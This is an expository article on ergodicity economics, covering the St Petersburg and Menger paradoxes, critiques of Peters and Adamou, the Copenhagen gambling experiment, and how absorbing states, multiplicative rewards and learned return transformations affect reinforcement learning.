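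In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the problem back. In his version, a first head on toss n raises the player's wealth from W to W × e^(2ⁿ), before she pays for the ticket. The logarithm of her wealth then rises by 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible value of n therefore adds 1 to her expected utility, which is again infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, since otherwise prizes could always be made large enough to give a game infinite expected utility. Samuelson and other leading economists accepted his argument.

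Peters (2011), who later developed ergodicity economics, argues that Menger made two mistakes. The smallest payout in his game is more than six times the player's wealth, so she would profit even if she spent everything she owned on a ticket. Menger also left out the cost of the ticket. A player with logarithmic utility refuses any price that could leave her with nothing, which in Menger's game is any price of at least e² (about 7.4) times her wealth. Peters concludes that logarithmic utility sets a finite maximum price and that the utility function does not need an upper limit.

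This corrects the claim that she would pay any price, but she would still pay any price below e² times her wealth. If a head on the first toss instead paid nothing, she would spend all but her last cent on a ticket with an even chance of winning nothing. Peters agrees that real people should not follow the criterion literally in such games.

Thorp dismisses games like Menger's because no real prize is unlimited. In Menger's game, a first head on the fifth toss pays about 79 trillion times the player's wealth, which nobody could provide. Limiting the prize removes the infinity but leaves the advice almost as extreme. Suppose the player has $1 million, can borrow to buy the ticket, and can never end up with more than $100 trillion. She would still pay about $7.39 million, which leaves her with $267 if the first toss lands heads.

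Peters uses the logarithm because it gives the time-average growth rate when gains and losses multiply wealth, not because it measures how much people value money. In his companion paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he complains that the freedom to choose a utility function "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". But he assumes that a player can make equivalent bets as often as she likes. If she could play Menger's game repeatedly, Peters thinks the growth rate would be a meaningful guide to the price. He describes a real offer of such a game as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says mathematics cannot help much with it.

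## Ergodicity economics, its critics and its experiments

Ergodicity economics assumes that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time, and uses this to explain behaviour that economists usually attribute to a personal taste for risk. The physicist Ole Peters began the programme with his work on the St Petersburg game, and in 2025 he and Alexander Adamou published a textbook, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) contrasts the approach with expected utility theory and reports an experiment that compares the two.

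In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) trace the disagreement to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli and others dealt with the St Petersburg game by replacing money with utility, but they still took expected values. Physicists first asked in the 1870s whether an expected value matches what happens over time. Peters and Adamou think economists should have gone back and asked the same question.

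Ergodicity economics combines a mathematical claim about averages, a claim about how people choose, and a recommendation about how they should choose. The mathematics could be right even if people don't choose as the theory predicts and have good reasons not to.

### One coin, repeated in two ways

The programme's standard example is a fair coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. If players stake everything every time, their expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round.

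A player who can choose her stake does better. If she puts a fraction f of her wealth on each toss, one head and one tail multiply it by

(1 + 0.5f) × (1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

This is largest at f = 0.25, which is the Kelly stake, and falls back to 1 at f = 0.5.

| Stake | Growth rate per round | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails (start = 1) | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
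| 10% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.6% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| 75% | −1.9% | 0.15 | 39.7 |
| 100% | −5.3% | 0.005 | 131 |

Peters and Gell-Mann also consider an additive version of the coin toss. A player starts with $1 and wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents in every round, however much she has. The first toss is the same in both games, but after 50 heads and 50 tails a player has $6 in the additive game and half a cent in the multiplicative one. After 100 tosses, about 86% of additive players have more than $1, compared with 14% of multiplicative players. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that judging whether a gamble is worth taking requires knowing how it repeats. They call the rule of repetition the "dynamic" and think that multiplicative dynamics usually describe real wealth better, since a millionaire and a poor person do not have the same chance of gaining $10,000.

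The programme also uses growth rates to explain why people cooperate and buy insurance. If two players each bet everything they have on their own coin toss, then pool their money and split it evenly after every round, each now loses only 0.2% a round in the long run. With three players, each gains 1.6% a round. Sharing leaves the expected value unchanged, so someone who considers only expected money would see no reason to share.

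### The ergodicity transformation

An ergodicity transformation is a function of wealth whose changes per round form an ergodic process, so its average change over many players in one round equals its average change over many rounds for one player.

In the additive game, as for Kelly's gambler who bets a dollar a week, the possible gains and losses in dollars and their odds are the same every round, so the average change in wealth approaches its expected value of 5 cents. The transformation is therefore wealth itself. The logarithm would not work, because a 50-cent gain changes log wealth a lot for a player with $1 and very little for a player with $100.

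In the multiplicative game, the transformation is the logarithm, because log wealth changes by ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 with the same odds in every round. The change in dollars, by contrast, depends on how much the player has.

Peters and Adamou generalise this. They look for an increasing function v(x) of wealth x that meets two conditions: its long-run growth rate must exist, and that rate must equal the expected growth rate. Independent changes with the same odds in every period are enough for both. If wealth also moves without jumps, v has to be a random walk with a constant drift α and a constant volatility β. They write the movement of wealth as

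dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB,

where a(x) is the average drift at wealth x, b(x) is the size of the random fluctuations there, and dB is a small random step. The slope of v must then be β/b(x), so the new scale is steep where fluctuations are small and flat where they are large, and all fluctuations come out the same size on it. Constant fluctuations give a linear v, and fluctuations in proportion to wealth give the logarithm. Fluctuations that grow with the square root of wealth give the square root, so the square-root bettor who seemed reckless on the 60/40 coin would be maximising growth in a world of that kind.

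The drift also has to be constant on the new scale. This is true only if

a(x) = b(x) × (α/β + b′(x)/2),

where b′(x) is the slope of b. Many ordinary situations fail this test. Consider someone who invests all her savings in shares and adds part of a fixed salary every year. Her fluctuations are proportional to her wealth, so v would have to be the logarithm. But saving $50,000 doubles the wealth of a person who has $50,000 and adds 5% to that of a millionaire, so the drift of log wealth isn't constant. If her investments grow, the salary eventually matters so little that her long-run growth rate still exists. That rate says nothing about how she should take the salary into account while it matters.

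If v is also a person's utility function, maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choices. Peters and Adamou prove that every utility function with a smooth enough inverse has some dynamics for which this is true. One of their examples is an exponential utility function, which an economist would call risk-seeking. It fits dynamics in which fluctuations shrink as wealth rises, so poor people gain by taking risks because wealth is hard to lose once gained.

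### What fails at zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the transformation for multiplicative games covers only positive wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann remark that multiplicative repetition treats zero as a special state, much like a ban on borrowing. The construction also fails at zero for a more basic reason: it needs changes whose odds stay the same in every round, and a player who has gone broke has no further changes.

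If the risk of ruin does not depend on the stake, the criterion no longer determines how much to bet. For example, if a bookmaker may run off with a bettor's whole account, her growth rate is minus infinity whatever she stakes.

The additive game has the opposite problem. Its growth rate of 5 cents a round takes no account of ruin, because a linear function is finite at zero and the calculation allows wealth to fall below zero and recover. The chance that a player with $1 and no credit eventually goes broke is between 52% and 61%.

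One remedy is to give ruin a finite value. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* does this by stopping play at a threshold and leaving the player a fixed residual sum. But if that sum is close to the threshold, a player whose wealth is near the threshold may do best to stake more than the Kelly amount. Suppose play stops at $100 or below and a stopped player always leaves with $90. A player with $105 who stakes 22% at even money and loses would have about $82, but she leaves with $90, so somebody else bears part of her loss. The paper proves that staking more than the Kelly amount can be best only if a single loss can take wealth from above the threshold to below the residual sum.

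In the exponential example of Peters and Adamou, some paths of wealth reach a boundary where debt becomes infinite. They keep only the paths that never reach it. With their numbers, about 6% of paths have already reached the boundary by the date for which they plot the distribution of wealth. Leaving these paths out is a legitimate way to describe the survivors, but a person choosing a strategy cannot exclude the possibility of reaching the boundary.

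### Whether expected utility assumes ergodicity

Peters accuses economists of assuming, without noticing, that expected values reflect what happens over time. Peters and Gell-Mann accept the expected value of a quantity only if it equals the quantity's average over time, because an individual lives through only one of the possible sequences of outcomes. They make an exception for groups that pool their resources.

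Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions and applies to a decision that one person makes once. Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage each derived it from conditions on consistent choice, without averaging over people or time. A gamble's expected utility is a score for comparing it with other gambles, and nobody has to receive it. Calculating it involves imagining outcomes that never happen, as people do whenever they plan for an uncertain future.

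Part of the dispute is over the word "ergodic". The economist Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, notes that the tosses of a fair coin are ergodic in the usual sense, since the share of heads converges to one half. Peters is asking about the player's wealth rather than the tosses. He and Adamou now say that they use "ergodic" only to mean that the time average equals the ensemble average.

Peters and Adamou put their complaint more sharply: "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". A player with linear utility accepts the +50%/−40% coin every time, and the probability that her utility ends up lower than it began approaches one as the rounds continue. This is correct, but like the donor who values every dollar equally, she never aimed at a high probability of ending up ahead. Peters and Adamou describe the expected value as a limit over infinitely many players and the time average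 as a limit over infinitely many rounds, and no real gamble reaches either limit.

Expected utility theory can also handle repeated bets. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford points out that any finite series of multiplicative bets is equivalent to a single gamble if the player cares only about the final sum. Ten tosses of the coin with everything at stake make one gamble with eleven possible outcomes. It returns 1.63 times her money on average, but she comes out ahead only 38% of the time. A person with linear utility would accept this gamble, and a person with logarithmic utility would refuse it. The theory takes full account of the dynamics in both cases, and they disagree because they value the outcomes differently.

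### Three rounds and the long run

Doctor and colleagues argue against the recommendation with a thought experiment. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000, so she is certain to end with less than half a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies her wealth by ten with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. Her chance of ending with $10 million under process B is above 99.9%.

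Measured in powers of ten, A has a growth rate of −3 a round. B has an expected growth rate of 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. A person who maximises the expected growth rate therefore chooses A, but Doctor and colleagues think virtually everyone would prefer B.

Peters (2020) published a reply on the next page of *Nature Physics*. He and Gell-Mann had already written in their earlier paper that the method gives little insight into one-off gambles that lead to nothing further. They regard such gambles as rare, since what a person wins or loses today affects what she can bet tomorrow. This defence is reasonable if the processes do continue. The disaster in B happens about once in 10,000 rounds and destroys far more than the player gains in between, so after about 7,000 rounds she is more likely than not to have less than she would have with A.

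But the defence no longer supports the recommendation when the choice covers only three rounds. Someone who goes on investing for ever afterwards has the same long-run growth rate whether she picks A or B, provided that her wealth never reaches zero. The three rounds change her log wealth by a finite amount, and that amount divided by an ever larger number of rounds shrinks to zero. To choose between A and B for the three rounds alone, she has to compare expected changes in log wealth, which is exactly what a person with logarithmic utility would do.

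Ford and Kay (2023) argue more broadly, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. They describe ergodicity economics as the old idea of maximising growth "with a new metaphysical justification". Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters and Adamou, replied in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch*. They say that Ford and Kay think the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, and they agree that the criticism would be justified if that were so.

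The later paper by Peters and Adamou gives Ford and Kay some support. Its criterion is to choose the process whose probability of leaving a person richer than any alternative would approaches one over time. Samuelson rejected this premise when Kelly's defenders used it. Peters and Adamou add that the randomness disappears only in the limit of infinite time. On their coin, a player who stakes 25% needs about 2,400 rounds, or 47 years at one toss a week, for a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%. During those years she still has to decide how to weigh a likely gain against a possible loss, and a utility function is one way to express that decision.

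Peters and Adamou also offer an evolutionary reason to maximise growth, which is that people who do so accumulate more than others in the long run and come to dominate. This too can take a long time. Suppose 1,000 players stake everything on each toss of the coin and another 1,000 stake a quarter of their wealth. After 100 rounds, the richest player will almost certainly be one who staked everything, but by round 1,000 it will almost certainly be one who staked a quarter. The argument is also about which strategies spread, and a person may have aims other than ending up with the most money.

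### Whether the theory can be wrong

Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at the University of California San Diego, argues in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2024) that the programme has produced few claims that evidence could refute and adds nothing to Kelly.

He grants one exception, which concerns how an investor divides her money between shares and a safe asset. To maximise growth, she should hold a fraction (μ − r)/σ² in shares, where μ is their expected return, r is the safe return and σ is the volatility of the share price. If μ is 7%, r is 2% and σ is 20%, the fraction is 125%, so she should borrow to buy more shares. The usual form of expected utility theory divides this fraction by her risk aversion, so with a risk aversion of 3 she would hold 42%. Data on investors' actual holdings could refute the first prediction more easily, because the second depends on risk aversion,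 which can differ from person to person.

Toda then sets a harder problem, in which a person earns an income in youth, middle age and retirement and must decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. A doctoral student can solve this on a computer with a utility function, but Toda doubts that ergodicity economics has an answer. Doctor and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they point out that people care about what they can spend over their lives, for instance while raising children. The difficulty is serious, because a person who literally wants only the fastest growth of her wealth should spend as little as possible until she dies.

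The theory does make at least one testable claim, however. Peters and Adamou point out that the dynamics of wealth come from a person's circumstances, so the theory fixes the utility function in advance. If an experimenter changes the dynamics, the person's apparent utility function should change with them. Expected utility theory with a fixed utility function predicts no such change, so an experiment could show either theory to be wrong.

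The theory can be impossible to refute if nobody controls the dynamics. Nearly every utility function suits some dynamics, so Peters and Adamou suggest using a person's choices to infer the dynamics she believes she faces. A researcher who does this can fit any consistent behaviour. The inference can also easily go wrong. In the boundary paper, all players have the same aim, but those close to the threshold stake less, and an economist who did not know about the threshold would conclude that they were more risk-averse.

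Another economist, John Quiggin, reads ergodicity economics as one of many rediscoveries of rank-dependent utility, a theory he proposed in 1982, though he says he has not followed all the details of Peters's argument (*Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, 2020). In that theory, people weight outcomes by how good or bad they are compared with the alternatives, and may give extreme outcomes more weight than their probability. Quiggin connects the two on the grounds that someone who keeps taking extreme risks with a low probability will very probably suffer the consequences eventually. A commenter on his post objected that Peters's theory has nothing to do with Quiggin's.

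The two theories work differently, because Peters changes the scale of wealth and leaves the probabilities alone, but one decision is not enough to tell them apart. A person with linear utility also refuses the +50%/−40% coin if she weights heads below 44% instead of at 50%, since 0.44 × 1.5 + 0.56 × 0.6 is just under 1. She would refuse the first toss of the additive game for the same reason, whereas Peters's player would accept it.

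### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people's attitude to risk changes with the dynamics. They recruited twenty people in Copenhagen, none with expertise in finance or a mathematical subject, and analysed the choices of eighteen, excluding one who fell asleep and one who failed to learn the task.

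Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). They first lay in a brain scanner and watched nine abstract images appear, 333 times in all, and saw how each changed their balance. On the additive day, an image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, it multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Half the group had the additive day first, and nobody told the participants that the days differed.

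They then made 312 choices on each day, each between two gambles. A gamble was a pair of images, with an even chance of getting either one. Participants did not see the results. At the end of the day, the computer drew ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the participant's balance. The stakes were high for an experiment, as a participant could take home up to $750.

Meder and colleagues described each person's choices by a number η, which measures aversion to risk. A value of 0 means linear utility, 0.5 means square-root utility, and 1 means logarithmic utility. Ergodicity economics predicts that η will be 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. If preferences are fixed, η should be the same on both days.

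| | Additive day | Multiplicative day |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk aversion (η) | 0 | 1 |
| Most likely value in the data | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Choices that fit logarithmic utility, where it disagrees with linear | 49% | 72% |

Every participant was more risk averse on the multiplicative day than on the additive day. The average increase in risk aversion was 1.00, with a 95% credible interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and the order of the days made no clear difference. All eighteen people were closer to the predicted pair of values than to having the same value on both days.

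The researchers also compared three models of the full set of choices. The first gave each person a single value of η for both days. The second was a version of prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses differently. The third fixed the group's average η at 0 on one day and 1 on the other, and let individuals vary around those averages. The third model described most participants best, with an estimated 97.6% probability that it was the most common of the three.

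The last row of the table is a more direct test, with a more mixed result. A person with linear utility and a person with logarithmic utility would pick different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices each day. On the multiplicative day, participants clearly leaned towards the logarithmic choice. The theory predicts that they would lean towards the linear choice on the additive day, but they split almost evenly, and Meder and colleagues report moderate evidence against the predicted preference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a shift in the predicted direction than for linear utility on the additive day.

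### What a utility theorist can answer

Doctor and colleagues examined a preliminary version of the study and thought it misapplied expected utility. Its models treat each choice as if participants received the resulting balance immediately. Participants actually received a payout that depended on ten outcomes together, and they knew this, so a utility theorist would apply the utility function to the payout.

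This correction alone does not explain the shift. A person with linear utility for the payout would choose the higher average on both days, but participants did so in only 28% of the decisive choices on the multiplicative day. A person with logarithmic utility for the day's balance would have been very cautious on the additive day, because a few bad outcomes could take that balance to zero. Participants were instead close to risk-neutral that day.

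A better answer is that gambles were harder to judge on the multiplicative day. People tend to underestimate the effect of repeated multiplication, and they avoid gambles whose odds they do not understand. Doctor and colleagues argue that this would make people more cautious on the multiplicative day whatever their utility function. Meder and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned the multiplicative images less well. Their estimates of η were just as precise on that day, and choices followed the differences in utility more closely. A partial replication found no strong evidence that people's ability to tell the images apart differed between the two conditions, even when they learned the images in a fifth of the time. These findings count against confusion about the images, but people may still have understood each image and distrusted the result of combining ten of them.

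The two days also differed in the effect of a rule that, for ethical reasons, nobody could end the experiment in debt. The rule had no effect on the multiplicative day, because multiplying by a positive number never brings a balance to zero, but three of the worst additive outcomes would have wiped out the initial 1,000 kroner. A participant who understood that the experimenters would absorb any further loss had a reason to take more risk on the additive day. Meder and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may affect that day more, but they take the good fit of a theory that ignores it as a sign that it was not critical.

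Doctor and colleagues also object that the study's version of prospect theory left out probability weights, which matter even when every chance is one half. This omission weakens the comparison between models, but it is less useful for explaining the shift, since a person should give an even chance the same weight on both days. They add that a clean refutation of expected utility would not be news. Economists have known of such refutations for decades, and many use prospect theory because of them.

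Eighteen people in one laboratory are too few to show how people in general behave, and Meder and colleagues say a general claim would need replication at several centres. Peters and Adamou cite one further experiment in support, in which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2022) compared respondents with and without a time limit.

Experimenters have to infer such preferences from people's choices, because the money people end up with is weak evidence of them. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) examines whether an observer could identify a growth maximiser from her wealth within a reasonable time, in games that range from additive to multiplicative. With the +50%/−40% coin, even after 312 rounds, the number of choices in one day of the Copenhagen experiment, a player who stakes the growth-optimal 25% of her wealth has only about a 72% chance of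 being ahead of one who stakes 10%.

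## Absorbing states and ergodicity in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "ergodic" usually describes how an agent moves between states. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. In the sense used so far, a reward process is ergodic if the time average of its rewards equals their ensemble average. A chain with an absorbing state and at least one other state is never ergodic, but its two reward averages may still be equal.

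### Chains and rewards

Once an agent fixes its policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain with a reward attached to each move. Baumann and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems connecting the chain to the rewards when there are finitely many states and the rewards are bounded.

The stronger result holds for an ergodic chain whose starting state is drawn at random in proportion to the long-run time spent in each state. The expected reward at every step then equals the long-run average reward along almost every run. The weaker result allows any starting state, as well as states that the chain eventually leaves for good. It requires only that the chain has no fixed cycle and has a single recurrent class, a group of states that the chain eventually enters and then revisits forever. The expected reward may at first differ from the long-run average, but it converges to it. Baumann and colleagues call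 this asymptotic ergodicity.

The ban on cycles is needed to exclude cases like a machine that alternates between a state worth 1 point and a state worth 0. It averages half a point per step, but if it always starts in the same state, its expected reward at each step keeps switching between 1 and 0 instead of converging.

Rewards can be ergodic even if the chain is not. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a process that never leaves its starting state and earns 1 point per step in every state. The chain is not ergodic, because its long-run behaviour depends on where it starts, but the reward averages 1 both over time and across runs.

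The same paper gives an example of the reverse case, but the example is mistaken. A process jumps between two states with probability one half, earning 1 point in one state and losing 1 point in the other. The paper treats these rewards as non-ergodic because their total is a random walk whose variance grows without limit, but ergodicity concerns the average reward per step. After 10,000 steps the total is typically about 100 points from zero, so the average is about 0.01 from zero, and it converges to the expected reward of zero. The stronger theorem in the 2026 paper covers this process.

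The theorems also have an unexpected consequence for the delivery robot that has a 1% chance of destruction on each trip through a crowd. If it always takes that route, it is certain to be destroyed eventually and to stay destroyed, so its chain has a single recurrent class and its rewards are asymptotically ergodic. The expected reward per trip falls to zero as fewer robots survive, and so does the average along each robot's own run. Baumann and colleagues nevertheless list such fatal states among the ways in which ergodicity breaks. They are right under the strict definition, since the expected reward on the first trip is 89 points rather than zero. In the long run, though, the two averages agree, so the harm from the robot's destruction does not depend on a difference between them.

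Neither theorem applies to the coin game with compounding wealth. The game is an MDP if the state includes the player's wealth, but the number of possible wealth levels is unlimited, and her wealth never settles into a stable distribution. Baumann and colleagues contrast a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a set level, which does settle, with a robot that must cover as much distance as possible, which by design does not. Rewards can also fail to settle because the environment changes or because other agents in it are still learning.

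### Why regret bounds assume a way back

Many regret guarantees depend on the assumption that the agent can always recover. Baumann and colleagues cite several papers that assume an ergodic MDP, in which the agent keeps returning to every state under any fixed policy.

This assumption limits how much reward an agent can lose from one mistake. Suppose the best policy earns 1 point a step, and after any mistake the agent can get back on course in about 50 steps. Each mistake loses at most about 50 points. An agent that makes 200 mistakes in its first million steps has a regret of at most about 10,000 points, or 1% of what it could have earned. If its mistakes become rarer over time, that share goes to zero. In an environment with a trap, such as Kosoy's two-state example, one mistake can lose all the remaining reward, so keeping mistakes rare is no longer enough.

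Baumann and colleagues suggest the looser condition that the agent must be able to leave every state and reach the states among which the best policy moves. This permits policies that get stuck in bad regions, as long as a better policy could get out. It still rules out traps, which no policy can escape.

Kelly betting relies on a similar assumption. Its guarantees require that the bettor can divide her money without limit, and Breiman compared her only with rivals who never risk losing everything in one round. Under these conditions, every loss is recoverable. A Kelly bettor on the 60/40 coin who has lost 99% of her wealth needs about 230 rounds of typical growth to win it back, so bad luck delays her much as a detour delays the learner. If there is a minimum bet, or the bookmaker may disappear with her money, some losses become final and the guarantees fail.

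The parallel is inexact because a bettor who can lose only her stake can make the assumption true by never staking everything, while a learner cannot choose whether its environment contains traps.

### The delivery robot's lifetime total

The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points if the robot survives. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. Baumann and colleagues compare the average points per trip, about 89 for the direct route and 80 for the safe route, and argue that the direct route looks better only because the comparison ignores the future.

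Measured by time, the direct route looks better still at first, with 8.9 expected points a step against 4. But a robot that always takes it completes its nth trip with probability 0.99ⁿ, so its expected total over n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This total never exceeds 8,910 points however long the robot is in service, while the total on the safe route keeps growing.

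| Time steps | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route | Chance of surviving the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,622 | 800 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 4,000 | 37% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 8,851 | 20,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 8,910 | 40,000 | 0.004% |

After about 1,900 time steps, the safe route has the higher expected total reward. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the crowd can therefore keep ordinary expected reward as the objective if the horizon is long enough.

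The same is true whenever rewards add up and each reward has an upper limit. If a policy is certain to end in ruin, its expected reward in a late round is at most that limit times the chance of surviving that long, which goes to zero. Any policy that keeps earning a positive average will eventually overtake the ruinous one, but this can take a long time. If the chance of destruction were one in a million per trip, the safe route would need about 19 million steps to catch up.

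A robot with a known retirement date can do better than either fixed rule. It maximizes its expected total reward by taking the safe route until about 800 steps remain and then going through the crowd, because by then it has less future reward to lose. A robot that follows this plan has a 56% chance of being destroyed before it retires. The plan is sensible if a working robot has no value after that date; otherwise, the designer should have included that value in the reward.

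Discounting can also shorten the horizon too much. Suppose the robot counts each trip's points on arrival and multiplies them by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a common choice, the direct route has about twice the value of the safe one. The safe route has the higher value only if the factor is above about 0.9992.

### When payoffs compound

The argument for a long horizon fails if payoffs multiply. If each round multiplies wealth by m with probability s and otherwise wipes it out, then each round multiplies expected wealth by m × s. For the all-in bettor on the 60/40 coin, this is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The payoff grows faster than the probability of survival shrinks, so a longer game makes staking everything look even better in expectation.

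The same can happen to the robot. Suppose that each successful trip through the crowd grows its owner's business by 2%, each safe trip grows it by 0.5%, and the business is worthless without the robot. A crowd trip then multiplies the expected size of the business by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, compared with 1.005 for a safe trip. After 1,000 trips, the expected size is about 17,000 times the starting size with crowd trips and 147 times with safe trips, but the robot has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving all the crowd trips. If a successful crowd trip added only 1%, the multiplier would be 0.9999, and the safe route would be better by expected value too.

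*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for payoffs that multiply. In one example, each step triples the payoff, and after each step the process has an even chance of moving to an absorbing state, where the payoff stays fixed. The process is sure to stop, and it lasts two steps on average. If each step added 3 points instead, the expected total would be 6. With multiplication, the expected payoff is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, because each further step is half as likely to be reached but triples the payoff.

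Another of their examples shows that "expected wealth in an endless game" can mean two things. Each round multiplies wealth by 2 or by 1/3, with equal probability. As with the +50%/−40% coin, expected wealth grows without bound, here by a factor of 7/6 a round, while almost every run goes to zero. If one first follows each run to its limit and then takes the expected value, the result is zero. An agent that cared about the expected value of its final wealth would refuse this game, as it would refuse to stake everything forever on the 60/40 coin.

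Baier and colleagues prove that, if the chain can get from every state to every other, this limit is zero when the time-average growth rate (the long-run average of the logarithm of the factors) is negative, and infinite when it is positive. So even an agent that maximises expected wealth in this sense must consider the growth rate, but only its sign. On the 60/40 coin, every stake above zero and below the critical 39% gives an infinite limit, so the agent has no reason to prefer the Kelly stake.

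Expected value and expected logarithm can disagree even when both are finite and the process is sure to stop. Baier and colleagues let an agent choose between multiplying its payoff by 4 for certain and a gamble that doubles the payoff, then repeats with probability 2/5 and otherwise stops. The gamble has a higher expected factor, 6, but a lower expected base-2 logarithm, 5/3 compared with 2. Its final factor is below 4 in 60% of cases and above 4 in only 16%.

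Baier and colleagues first exclude factors of zero to simplify their proofs. They then add them back by making any state with such a factor absorbing, since a product that reaches zero stays zero. If the agent is certain to reach an absorbing state under every policy, a computer can find the highest expected product in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Otherwise, the computer may have to find the sign of a growth rate, which can require comparing products of enormous powers. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method exists for this comparison.

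*An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (2020) considers a model where the next state is a linear function of the current one plus noise. It finds that the best policy depends on the noise when rewards are multiplied, but not when they are added.

### Whether average reward is enough

Average-reward learning drops the discount factor and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward per step as the run grows long. Baumann and colleagues argue in both papers that this does not solve the problem, because it still takes an expected value before letting time go to infinity. Whether this objection holds depends on the environment.

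They are wrong about environments with finitely many states and bounded rewards in which each policy leads to a single recurrent class. Almost every run of such a policy has the same long-run average reward, so taking the expected value of that average doesn't change it. The robot is close to this case. If it starts in working order, the direct route averages 0 points a step in the long run and the safe route averages 4, so an average-reward learner picks the safe route. The learner may even be too cautious, because a one-off gain adds nothing to an average over endless steps. It would turn down a billion points for a single trip through the crowd, since a 1% chance of destruction lowers its expected average from 4 to 3.96.

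The objection is stronger when a policy can lead to several separate classes of states. Suppose an agent must choose between a room where it earns 4 points a step and a door that leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 points a step or a room worth nothing. It can never leave the room it enters. Average-reward learning picks the door, because its expected average of 5 is more than 4, and half of the agents that take the door earn nothing from then on. But maximising the time average doesn't settle the choice, because the door has two possible time averages and the agent needs a rule for weighing 10 against 0. It could use the logarithm, but the rewards here add rather than multiply, so ergodicity economics gives no reason to.

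Baumann and colleagues mention a robot that might be deployed in a small town or a big city, where its chances of being destroyed differ. They warn that averaging over the two places may favour a policy that is best in neither. This can happen if the robot doesn't know which place it is in. If it does know, its policy can prescribe a different route for each place, and averaging does no harm.

With compounding wealth, where rewards have no upper limit, their claim is correct. In the +50%/−40% coin game, staking everything gives an expected average gain per round that grows without limit, while almost every player's own average gain goes to zero. Taking the limit before the expected value would rule out that stake but, again, would not identify the Kelly stake. An average-reward learner finds the Kelly stake if its reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth.

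### Learning the transformation from data

A programmer who knows that wealth compounds can supply the logarithm by hand. If the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to learn a suitable transformation, and the 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues proposes a way to do this:

1. Run a policy and record the return R, which is the total reward so far, after each step. In the coin game this is the player's wealth.
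2. For each step, square the next change in R, take the logarithm, and plot the result against R.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the points, and undo the logarithm to get m(R), the typical squared change at each level of return.
4. Build a function h whose slope at R is 1/√m(R), much as Peters and Adamou do for known dynamics.
5. Train the agent on the changes in h(R) instead of the changes in R.

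If a player stakes everything on the +50%/−40% coin, the typical change is about 45% of her wealth. The slope of h is then proportional to 1/wealth, so h is a logarithm. The method evens out the size of the changes but doesn't check that their average is also constant, so it only approximates an ergodicity transformation.

The paper tests this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Over 100,000 training episodes, PPO agents learned what fraction of their wealth to stake on the coin. They then played 100 test games of 1,000 rounds each, starting with a wealth of 100.

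| What the agent learned from | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With either transformation, the typical player made a large gain instead of losing nearly everything. Neither agent quite matched the Kelly bettor, whose median would be about 50,000. The means are not very informative, because a few lucky games dominate them. When Baumann and colleagues ran the agent trained on plain wealth a million times, its mean rose from 115 to about 48,000. Some agents trained on transformed returns also got stuck at a stake of zero.

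Other researchers have used fixed transformations to make agents cautious, most often an exponential function of the return. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the exponential is an ergodicity transformation only if returns grow like the logarithm of time. Returns might grow this way for a robot arm that moves quickly towards a target and then slows as it gets close. In the coin game, the growth of wealth speeds up instead, and agents trained with the cautious version of the exponential always learned to bet nothing.

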